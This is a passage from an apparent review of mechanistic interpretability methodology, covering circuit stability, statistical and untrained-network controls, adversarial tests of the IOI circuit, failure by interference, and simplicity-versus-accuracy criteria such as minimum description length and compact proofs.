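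Even the figure of 0.27 makes the real circuits look more stable than they are. About 40% of the equal-size pairs have 5,000 edges or more, and at those sizes the claim never changes for real or random circuits. Without those pairs, the rates at which the claim changes, calculated from Mahale's figures, are about 0.45 for real circuits and 0.70 for random ones. The lower rate for real circuits shows that the searches find something, but different settings still lead to different claims in nearly half of the remaining pairs.

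Agreeing on one choice wouldn't solve the problem. If all analysts used the same score, the flip rate across all sizes would still be 59%, and if they agreed on any other single choice instead, it would be above 70%.

The study covers only one model and one task, which Mahale names as the limitation most likely to change the result. The surviving analyses are also unbalanced, since 52% of them come from one of the four scores.

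### Do unstable circuits compute different things?

Changing claims would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models (their "phantom specialisation"). Mahale tested this by comparing which prompts each circuit got right, using a measure called *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and therefore not interchangeable.

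A low kappa is only weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges and were right about 51% of the time. Two circuits that barely perform the task will disagree whatever they contain. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few errors. Two circuits could also share a mechanism and still make unrelated errors because ablation disturbed them in different ways.

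The Pythia study has a similar weakness. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts in the four larger models. But those circuits averaged 88 to 96% accuracy, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Their case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the transfer tests and interchange interventions, which Mahale's study lacks.

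| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, IOI | Five Pythia models, mainly copying |
| What varied | The analyst's settings | How common the words were |
| Search | Mostly gradient estimates | Testing edges one at a time |
| Quality of circuits | About 51 to 95% accurate | At least 80% of the full model's accuracy, except in the smallest model |
| Evidence about function | Agreement on right and wrong answers | Transfer, added edges and interchange interventions |

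The search method may account for much of the difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG, a gradient method, to find circuits of the same sizes, those circuits kept only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. The circuits found by their usual method kept 79 to 99%.

The two findings are compatible because changing the words can alter a circuit's edges without altering what it does, while changing the settings can produce circuits that hardly work. Transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would show whether those circuits are interchangeable. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

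### Held-out prompts and repeated searches

The simplest protection against overfitting is to keep some prompts out of the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided each set of 1,500 prompts into 1,050 for finding circuits, 225 for choosing the cut-off and 225 for the final score. They also chose the cut-off on the mixed-frequency control prompts, so that it wouldn't favor one frequency band. But held-out prompts built from the same template protect only against quirks of the sample, so they don't replace a transfer test.

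For repeated searches, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend a *bootstrap*:

1. From a dataset of n prompts, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Run the whole search again on the new dataset.
3. Do this at least 100 times.
4. Report the average overlap between the resulting circuits, and how much their error rates vary.

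They tried this on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and a year-comparison task in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the year-comparison task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration yielded 10 edges and another 28, with only three in common. Their error rates were 20% and 19%, too close to be much of a reason to prefer either.

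Some of the variation between prompts may be real. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, without gradient estimates, and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The effect of an edge in a special mechanism should vary like this, because the edge matters on some inputs and not on others. Before averaging the scores, an analyst should check whether the prompts with high scores have something in common.

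Noise alone could cause low overlap, so low overlap doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good. It also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, as the Pythia circuits showed. When overlap is low, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most of the searches select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their study.

### Random circuits and formal tests

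Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison with random parts into a statistical test for whole circuits. They built each of 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They then tested whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all such random circuits, with a 5% risk of a false positive. To pass, the proposed circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

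The test's difficulty depends on how the random circuits are built. All 75 Pythia copying circuits beat 100 random sets of edges, but those sets didn't have to form connected paths, so many of them may have carried no signal to the output. The IOI circuit passed a harder version, in which the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

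- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should outscore each other on about equally many prompts.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

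Researchers applied these tests to two circuits that programmers had built into a model and four that had been found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
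| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year comparison | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that fails these tests can still be useful. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model does better, not by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails. A circuit passes the first two tests when the data show no difference or dependence, so it may pass only because the dataset is too small to show one. The minimality results are the most useful for an analyst because they led to specific cuts. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the year-comparison circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

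### Untrained networks

The untrained-network control that exposed the flexible alignment maps works for other methods too.

Sparse autoencoders often fail this test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the features scored about equally well for trained and random networks. When they replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

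That control suggests that an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing because a random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks by counting how many different tokens activated a feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few.

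*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general procedure for such comparisons:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T.
2. Give the network new random weights, apply the whole method again, and record that score.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B random scores.
4. Count how many of them are at least as high as T, and call this k. The p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

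With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even this few can be enough for significance at the 0.05 level. The paper's example uses *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. The words of a review reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to detect it.

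A probe could also give a false impression of generality. If it detects sentiment in both film and restaurant reviews but works equally well on an untrained network, it may be relying on words that both kinds of review share, such as "awful", rather than on a general representation of sentiment.

Full randomisation also destroys all of the network's learned structure at once. A researcher can randomise a single layer to find out what it contributes, or compare the network with an earlier checkpoint to find out what late training added.

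### Fixing the analysis in advance

These checks help little if an analyst tries many and reports only the one that worked. *Preregistration* means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Mahale fixed in advance the settings, the program that produced the claims and the thresholds for success, and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale recorded each departure from the plan in a dated log, noting whether the affected result was already known.

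A plan can still specify a misleading measurement. Mahale planned to test whether the claims differed more often than the circuits' right and wrong answers did. The overall result met the threshold, but when each circuit size was tested separately, the result missed it at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both results, so readers can see that the first depended on mixing sizes.

Lan and colleagues propose shared guidelines and a public platform for replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Their motivating example is a pair of reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks learn group operations. Preregistration suits studies that test a hypothesis, but researchers need to explore freely to find one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations.

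Mahale's procedure could also test a choice between one mechanism and several. The analyst would list the defensible settings, write down in advance which results count as "one" and which as "several", and run the analysis with every combination of them. Under Mahale's rule, the analyst accepts a claim if at least 1 − α of the analyses support it, where α is the tolerated disagreement. With α set at 20%, the claim would need support from at least 80% of the analyses, whereas the leading claim about the IOI circuit had 41%.

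## Testing a simple account on inputs it was not built from

An explanation can hold under every reasonable choice of method and still fail on inputs outside the dataset it came from. A simple account built from a sample of inputs tends to keep the parts of the network that often matter in that sample and leave out the rest. If the network needs some of the omitted parts for other inputs, the account will match the network on the sample but not on those inputs.

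An average score can hide a circuit's failure on rare inputs. Suppose that 95% of the test sentences are of a familiar kind and 5% are of a rare kind. A circuit matches the network's answer on 99% of the familiar sentences but only 20% of the rare ones. Its average is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 95%. A second circuit that matches the network on 95% of each kind has about the same average, but only the second circuit supports a claim about a general mechanism.

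### Simplified models that generalise differently

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in two-layer transformers they had trained to close brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to attend to the most recent bracket at the right depth.

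The researchers then compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only four dimensions. Interpretability researchers often make a similar reduction when they plot the main directions in a network's activations and interpret the plot. The compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model's predictions differed much more from the original's. An analyst who treated the four dimensions as the whole mechanism would have thought it less general than it was.

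Another simplification led to the opposite mistake by making the mechanism look more general than it was. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the top-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

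The compression probably failed because it kept the directions along which the activations varied most. Those directions carried coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar sequences but not for new ones. Fitting the compression to a wider range of sequences might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a lot on unfamiliar inputs while accounting for little of the variation.

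Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Compressed heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name, and small for spaces and keywords. With one head compressed, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated names in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no gap, so a new kind of input doesn't always expose a difference. The models were small, and only one part was simplified at a time. The gaps could be larger when an explanation simplifies a whole circuit.

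### Worst cases for the IOI circuit

Familiar inputs can also defeat a circuit. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for ordinary task sentences on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They measured the difference with the *KL divergence*:

D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 when p and q are identical. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, the circuit gives that token a probability of e^−D.

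They tested a million pairs of sentences per task, using the second sentence in each pair to supply the activations for everything outside the circuit. These are the results when the two IOI sentences had the same place and object, with similar restrictions for the other tasks:

| Divergence from the full model | IOI | Docstring | Year comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
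| Worst | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of its answer, the mean IOI score means that the circuit gives the same answer a probability of 55%, and the worst score means a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The year-comparison circuit was much more reliable, and its top answers were valid years even in its ten worst cases.

In all ten of the worst IOI cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model named the right person and the circuit repeated the giver's name. In a sentence where Jacob gave Stephen a necklace, for example, the circuit answered "Jacob". Eight of the ten sentences involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although the dataset also included bones, computers and snacks. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If so, GPT-2 small has a special mechanism that the standard account of IOI omits.

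The ten sentences also fit other explanations. Rachel is the giver in four of them, and in four the replacement sentence happens to share a name with the original, which could disrupt the circuit. Grouping all the sentences by object gives stronger evidence that the object matters, since the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects in the highest percentiles. The researchers had not found which parts were responsible.

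The average depended heavily on the replacement sentences. When the replacements could have a different place and object, the mean IOI divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. The researchers consider this a fair test because the standard account of the circuit does not use places or objects. But the change also feeds unfamiliar signals into the circuit, which may cause some of the increase.

Later work found that the same circuit can also fail in the opposite direction, for example by scoring artificially high on sentences that mention Mary twice. Nainani and colleagues traced those scores to individual heads. On these sentences, head 6 in layer 8 divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attended mainly to "John" in the circuit. The circuit would have passed a test that checked only its answers.

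### When sound and faulty mechanisms compete

A network can get a task wrong even when some of its parts handle it correctly. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The models had to complete lines of Python such as "print(str(str(245" with the right number of closing parentheses. Each model has a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, which gives four sub-tasks.

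All seven models were almost perfect with one or two parentheses. With three, accuracy ranged from 0% in GPT-2 XL to 100% in Llama2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. With four, all the GPT-2 models scored 0%, Llama2-7b scored 1%, and the best model, CodeLlama-7b, scored 87%.

For each attention head and neuron, the researchers converted its contribution at the last position into logits and checked which of the four tokens it favoured. They counted a head or neuron as reliable on a sub-task if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time.

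| Model | Heads reliable on one sub-task | Heads reliable on several | Neurons reliable on one sub-task | Neurons reliable on several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 2 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Llama2-7b | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

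Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b was the only head in any of the models that was reliable on all four sub-tasks. It was nearly perfect and beat the full model's average of 96%.

Being reliable on one sub-task doesn't make a part a special mechanism. A neuron that always favours one parenthesis will be right whenever one parenthesis is the answer and wrong otherwise. Many of the parts in the table may be of this kind, because the researchers found almost none that promoted a token only when it was correct. Each neuron can also only add a positive or negative multiple of one fixed vector, so it can favour one set of tokens when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The researchers therefore conclude that a neuron can be reliable on at most two sub-tasks.

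The final logits are roughly the sum of all these contributions, so many faulty parts can outweigh a sound one. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the logit for four parentheses, which is the right answer, while 50 other parts each add 0.08 to the logit for three. The wrong answer then has the higher logit, 4.0 to 3.0. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5 puts the right answer ahead, 4.5 to 4.0.

To correct the models, the researchers ranked the heads by how many sub-tasks each was reliable on, then by a combination of precision and recall, and multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses. Amplifying 20 heads had little effect on the general programming ability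 of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and raised Llama2-7b's score on a programming benchmark from 11.58% to 17.07%.

GPT-2 XL contains the information needed to choose the right number of closing parentheses, but in normal operation other contributions outweigh it. The model failed every time with three or four, yet amplifying a few of its existing heads was enough to produce the right answers, so it would be wrong to say either that it has the rule or that it lacks it. The same heads served all four sub-tasks, so the correction can't have worked just by pushing the model towards longer answers.

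That conclusion covers only prompts built from one template, and the researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit of steering. They also looked only at parts that write directly to the output, so two heads in the table could depend on the same earlier computation. The number of mechanisms could therefore be much smaller than the number of parts listed.

### The argument from exceptions

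In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) see failures of this kind as a reason to put less effort into the whole field. They point out that the weights of advanced models fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph of explanation. Any summary that short will keep the general patterns and lose the rare cases for which no simple rule works. The risks often lie in those cases, so an explanation may be least informative about the behavior people most need to understand.

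Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind. After months of work, researchers identified a group of parts that seemed responsible for a task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying high-level patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't address exceptions.

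Researchers need a precise rule before they can recognise an exception to it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could tell that the IOI circuit does badly on sentences about necklaces and kisses because the circuit gives a definite output for every sentence. The parentheses study went further and explained the errors as well as the rule. Studying high-level patterns doesn't avoid the problem, since a direction that seems to represent honesty on one set of inputs is also a summary and may fail on others.

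This reply works only if researchers search for exceptions, and they may still miss the dangerous ones. Potts himself can't point to a case where interpretability has clearly made AI safer, and would rely mainly on adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term. Barez and colleagues add that how well an intervention generalises also depends on effects such as self-repair, so even an accurate account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control. The argument from exceptions is strong against explanations that rest on average scores, but much weaker against those that include their known exceptions.

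Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. The experiments in *The Hazards of Explanation*, a 2013 paper by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, support a narrower point. The researchers asked 240 people to learn which of two categories each of ten imaginary vehicles belonged to. People could memorise each vehicle's colour or notice that one category suited cold climates and the other warm ones. Half had to explain each vehicle's category as they studied it, and the other half said what they were thinking.

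When the climate pattern had two exceptions, 52% of the explainers never learned all ten vehicles, compared with 25% of the others. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm. In a second experiment, about which people give to charity, explaining again increased errors only when the patterns had exceptions. Williams and colleagues add that ignoring exceptions can help, for instance when the data are noisy.

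A follow-up suggests that the hazard can also be a benefit. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed people eight imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. An obvious rule about habitat fitted six of them, and a subtler rule about snout direction fitted all eight. For some participants, the two exceptions to the habitat rule were both newborns, so "habitat, except for newborns" also predicted every case. Explainers were still more likely than other participants to find the snout rule, although in the first experiment the effect was not significant for the newborn version alone. Their dislike of exceptions helped them find a better rule because this set of creatures had a rule without exceptions.

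None of these participants could run new experiments, and they had only seconds to study each item. The results are a reason to expect that researchers will favour general mechanisms too readily, and to make searching for exceptions part of the method, but they don't show that explanations of networks have to leave exceptions out.

### Stating a range and testing it

A claim about a mechanism should state which inputs it covers and how closely the explanation should match the network on them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an exact version. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from chosen inputs x₁ to x_k and requires that

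‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of any of them.

Here f_C is the circuit's output with the rest of the network held fixed, and f_G is the full network's output. ε sets the range and δ sets the tolerance. A proof of this condition rules out every counterexample in the range, which sampling cannot do. But the range covers only small numerical changes around known inputs, such as slightly brighter pixels, and replacing "drink" with "necklace" is a much larger change.

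For most explanations of language models, researchers have to test the range instead:

1. Write down the range before testing, including the templates, the vocabulary, the lengths and the replacement inputs. Say how close a match has to be.
2. Group the inputs by properties that the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the object in an IOI sentence. Report the score and the number of inputs for each group, along with the worst score overall.
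3. Predict what the network will do on new inputs, mistakes included, and only then run it. Choose inputs on which a general and a special account disagree.
4. Search for counterexamples. Start from the worst inputs and change one property at a time.
5. If a counterexample holds up, narrow the range or revise the mechanism, and test the result on fresh inputs.

For IOI, the romantic-context hypothesis predicts that the circuit will also do badly on roses and love letters, which were not among the eight objects tested. If it does badly on bricks as well, something other than romantic context is causing the problem.

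The predictions in step 3 should cover the network's mistakes, because a circuit can be more accurate than its network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in an image classifier reached an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the full network. The higher accuracy may be useful, but it doesn't show that the circuits would predict which images the network gets wrong.

In step 4, a single input can make an account look better or worse than it is. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit may compute a very different function from the network and happen to agree with it on one input. Adding the right connections can then worsen the match on that input while improving it overall. A counterexample is more convincing if it recurs across similar inputs and with different replacement sentences.

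*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proves, under idealised conditions, that a classifier that works well on both familiar and new data will have similar circuits for the same class in each. It doesn't prove the converse, so researchers who compare circuits to avoid some of this testing have no guarantee that similar circuits mean good performance on new data.

Finding a mechanism in other networks doesn't show which inputs a simple account of it holds for. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that one type of attention head developed at consistent times in Pythia models trained from different random starting points. This is evidence of universality across models, but it doesn't show that an account of the head would hold on new inputs.

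For random tests within the range, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many inputs are enough to bound a high percentile of divergence. Each random input has a 95% chance of scoring below the 95th percentile, so the chance that 59 independent inputs all do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. A researcher who tests 59 inputs can therefore be 95% confident that the highest divergence among them is at least the 95th percentile. For the 99th percentile, 1,049 inputs are enough to use the sixth-highest divergence as the bound. But if the explanation fails on only one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,049 has about a 90% chance of missing every failure, so finding rare exceptions calls for a directed search.

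## Weighing simplicity against accuracy

When researchers find exceptions to a general rule, they can keep the rule and list the exceptions, or replace it with several special rules that fit better. Accuracy alone will nearly always favour the special rules, because each extra rule can cover cases the others miss. Taken to its limit, choosing on accuracy alone leads to a complete record of the network's arithmetic on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this record the *straightforward explanation*. It is perfectly accurate and every step in it is causal, but it compresses nothing.

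### Reasons to prefer a simple explanation

One reason to prefer short explanations is that people can check, remember and apply them. Another is that explanations with few adjustable parts are less likely to overfit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argues that simplicity is itself evidence of truth.

Swinburne's idea needs care with neural networks. Training rewards correct outputs however complicated the computation behind them is, so a network may actually use twenty special mechanisms where one rule would do. Simplicity is a good reason to choose one account over another when both pass the same tests, but not to ignore a test that one of them fails.

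"Simple" also has several meanings. An explanation can be *short to state*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call conciseness and measure in bits. It can have *few parts*, which they call parsimony, although a very complicated part counts the same as a trivial one. Or it can be *easy to follow*, which depends on the reader. The 26-head circuit for IOI has few parts and an easy three-step summary, but writing it out exactly takes more than five million weights. Conversely, a trigonometric formula may take fewer bits than a list of plain cases that anyone could apply.

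Sparse autoencoders usually minimise the number of active features, which is one measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimising description length instead avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

### Four views of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities of a good explanation from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

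| View | Main idea | Virtues it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | A good explanation makes the data probable | Accuracy, precise predictions, prior plausibility, accounting for many observations together |
| Kuhnian, after the historian Thomas Kuhn | Scientists weigh several values when they choose a theory | Consistency, simplicity, success on new data |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | A good explanation can't easily bend to fit whatever happens | Testable predictions, being hard to vary |
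| Nomological | A good explanation appeals to general laws | Lawfulness |

They give most of the virtues a formula. The one closest to the choice between general and special mechanisms is *co-explanation*, which measures how much better an explanation E accounts for observations together than one at a time:

CoEx(E) = log₂ [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose that under a general account, one mechanism handles both name orders in IOI, and training had a 50% chance of getting it right. The network then has a 50% chance of handling each order and the same chance of handling both, because the orders succeed or fail together. Under a special account with two independent mechanisms at the same odds, the chance of handling both is only 25%. If the network does handle both, the general account has log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit of co-explanation and the special account has none. The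 general account is also riskier, because a network that handled only one order would refute it but not the special account.

An explanation E is *hard to vary* if no small edit increases log P(data | E) − k(E), where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. An ad hoc exception improves the fit but adds complexity, so it is justified only if log P(data | E) increases by more than k(E) does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rated four kinds of method by how well each accounts for these virtues. Grouping a network's inputs into clusters gives a testable summary but no causal steps. Sparse autoencoders use one dictionary for all inputs, so they offer some co-explanation, but researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification, so the results may be easy to vary. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers mostly study them one at a time, and few laws predict which circuits a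 network will contain. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about accuracy, looked promising because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and because they apply to methods, they can't be used to decide which of two circuits is better.

The philosopher Clark Glymour rejects probabilistic measures of explanatory virtue. He argues that they fail on standard examples of scientific explanation, notably causal explanation, that they don't match people's judgements of explanatory power in psychological studies, and that they don't help anyone select hypotheses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly avoid the problem with causal explanation by requiring an explanation to be causal before they score it. This rules out a formula that predicts ice cream sales from shark attacks, however accurate it is. But they don't test whether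 explanations with high scores hold up better later, so they don't answer Glymour's objection about selecting hypotheses.

### Minimum description length

The *minimum description length* principle puts simplicity and accuracy on one scale. It prefers the explanation E with the smallest total

L(E) + L(data | E)

where L(E) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and L(data | E) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. When k is a description length in bits, this total is the hard-to-vary score with its sign reversed.

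Take an invented behaviour in which a network answers yes or no to 10,000 inputs. Since there are only two answers, correcting a rule just means listing the inputs on which it fails. If it fails on a share p of n inputs, the list takes about n × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The general account is one 200-bit rule. The special account has twenty 100-bit rules, each of which includes the condition under which it applies.

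| Account | Bits for the rules | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rule | 200 | 500 | 2,864 | 3,064 |
| Twenty special rules | 2,000 | 50 | 454 | 2,454 |
| One general rule with fewer exceptions | 200 | 100 | 808 | 1,008 |

With 500 exceptions, the general rule takes longer to describe than the special ones, but with 100, its description is less than half as long as theirs. The two descriptions are the same length when the general rule has about 364 exceptions.

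Which account is shorter also depends on the language in which the analyst writes the rules. If each special rule took 140 bits instead of 100, the special account would take 3,254 bits, and the general rule with 500 exceptions would be shorter. A different language could also shorten the special account. Suppose the twenty rules share a 100-bit template and differ only in a 20-bit entry. Stating the template once brings the rules down to 500 bits and the total to 954. It is then debatable whether the account still describes twenty mechanisms or one mechanism with a table of twenty settings.

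The choice of inputs matters just as much. If all 500 exceptions involve an unusual kind of input, and the analyst draws a new sample in which that kind is a fifth as common, the general rule has about 100 exceptions and gives the shorter account. Sample size can also reverse the result, because an account states its rules once but lists more exceptions as the sample grows. With the same error rates and only 1,000 inputs, the general rule takes 486 bits and the special rules take 2,045. With 100,000 inputs, they take 28,840 and 6,541 bits.

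Sample size is a serious problem for interpretability because an analyst can run a network on as many inputs as they like. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting a minimum accuracy and choosing the least complex explanation that reaches it. In the example, the general rule is right on 95% of inputs and the special rules on 99.5%, so an analyst who needs 90% accuracy should choose the general rule, and one who needs 99% should choose the special ones. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and ability to compute.

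The bits in the example describe only the network's outputs, so the shortest explanation may still get the mechanism wrong. To prevent this, Gauderis and colleagues require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct that part's behavior within a chosen tolerance.

Statisticians have older formulas for the same trade-off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln P, where k is now the number of fitted parameters and P is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of data points. Philosophers of science who defend a role for simplicity in mechanistic explanation disagree about how much these formulas help. One position is that they suit some submodels but help little in comparing whole mechanisms. For example, they might suit a curve for how a head's attention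 rises with the size of a number.

The invented example supports that position. Each account has one fitted number, its error rate, so k is 1 for both. AIC is about 3,972 for the general rule and 632 for the special ones, and lower is better. The special account's AIC would still be about 632 if it needed two hundred rules to reach the same accuracy, because AIC adds no penalty for rules without fitted numbers.

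### Compact proofs

A *compact proof* measures an explanation by the work it saves. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every input, but a good explanation should make most of those runs unnecessary. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Fix the task, the range of inputs and the score.
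2. Use the explanation to design a *verifier*, a program that takes in the network's weights and returns a number b.
3. Prove mathematically that, whatever the weights are, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy.
4. Run the verifier on the actual weights. The argument from step 3 and the record of this run together prove that the accuracy is at least b.

The number of arithmetic operations in step 4 stands for the length of the proof. A mistaken explanation produces a low value of b, but it can't produce a false guarantee, because step 3 holds for any weights.

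Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The models read four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. They all worked in roughly the same way: the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, almost regardless of their order, and then copies what it attends to.

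Running a model on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. For the sequence 9, 5, 30, 12, the verifier keeps the largest number, 30, and the last number, 12. It then checks sequences in which the remaining numbers are all 9s or all 5s, along with those that contain only 30 and 12. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original sequence. The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

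The shortest proofs also use the claim that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful one is present. If the model could fail in that worst case, the verifier counts the whole group as wrong.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
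| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, with cruder estimates of the combined effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show that proofs of about the same length can give very different guarantees. Gross and colleagues found that the difference came partly from how well the explanation fitted each model. Some short proofs treat a model's attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on size. These proofs tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for models that fitted this pattern more closely.

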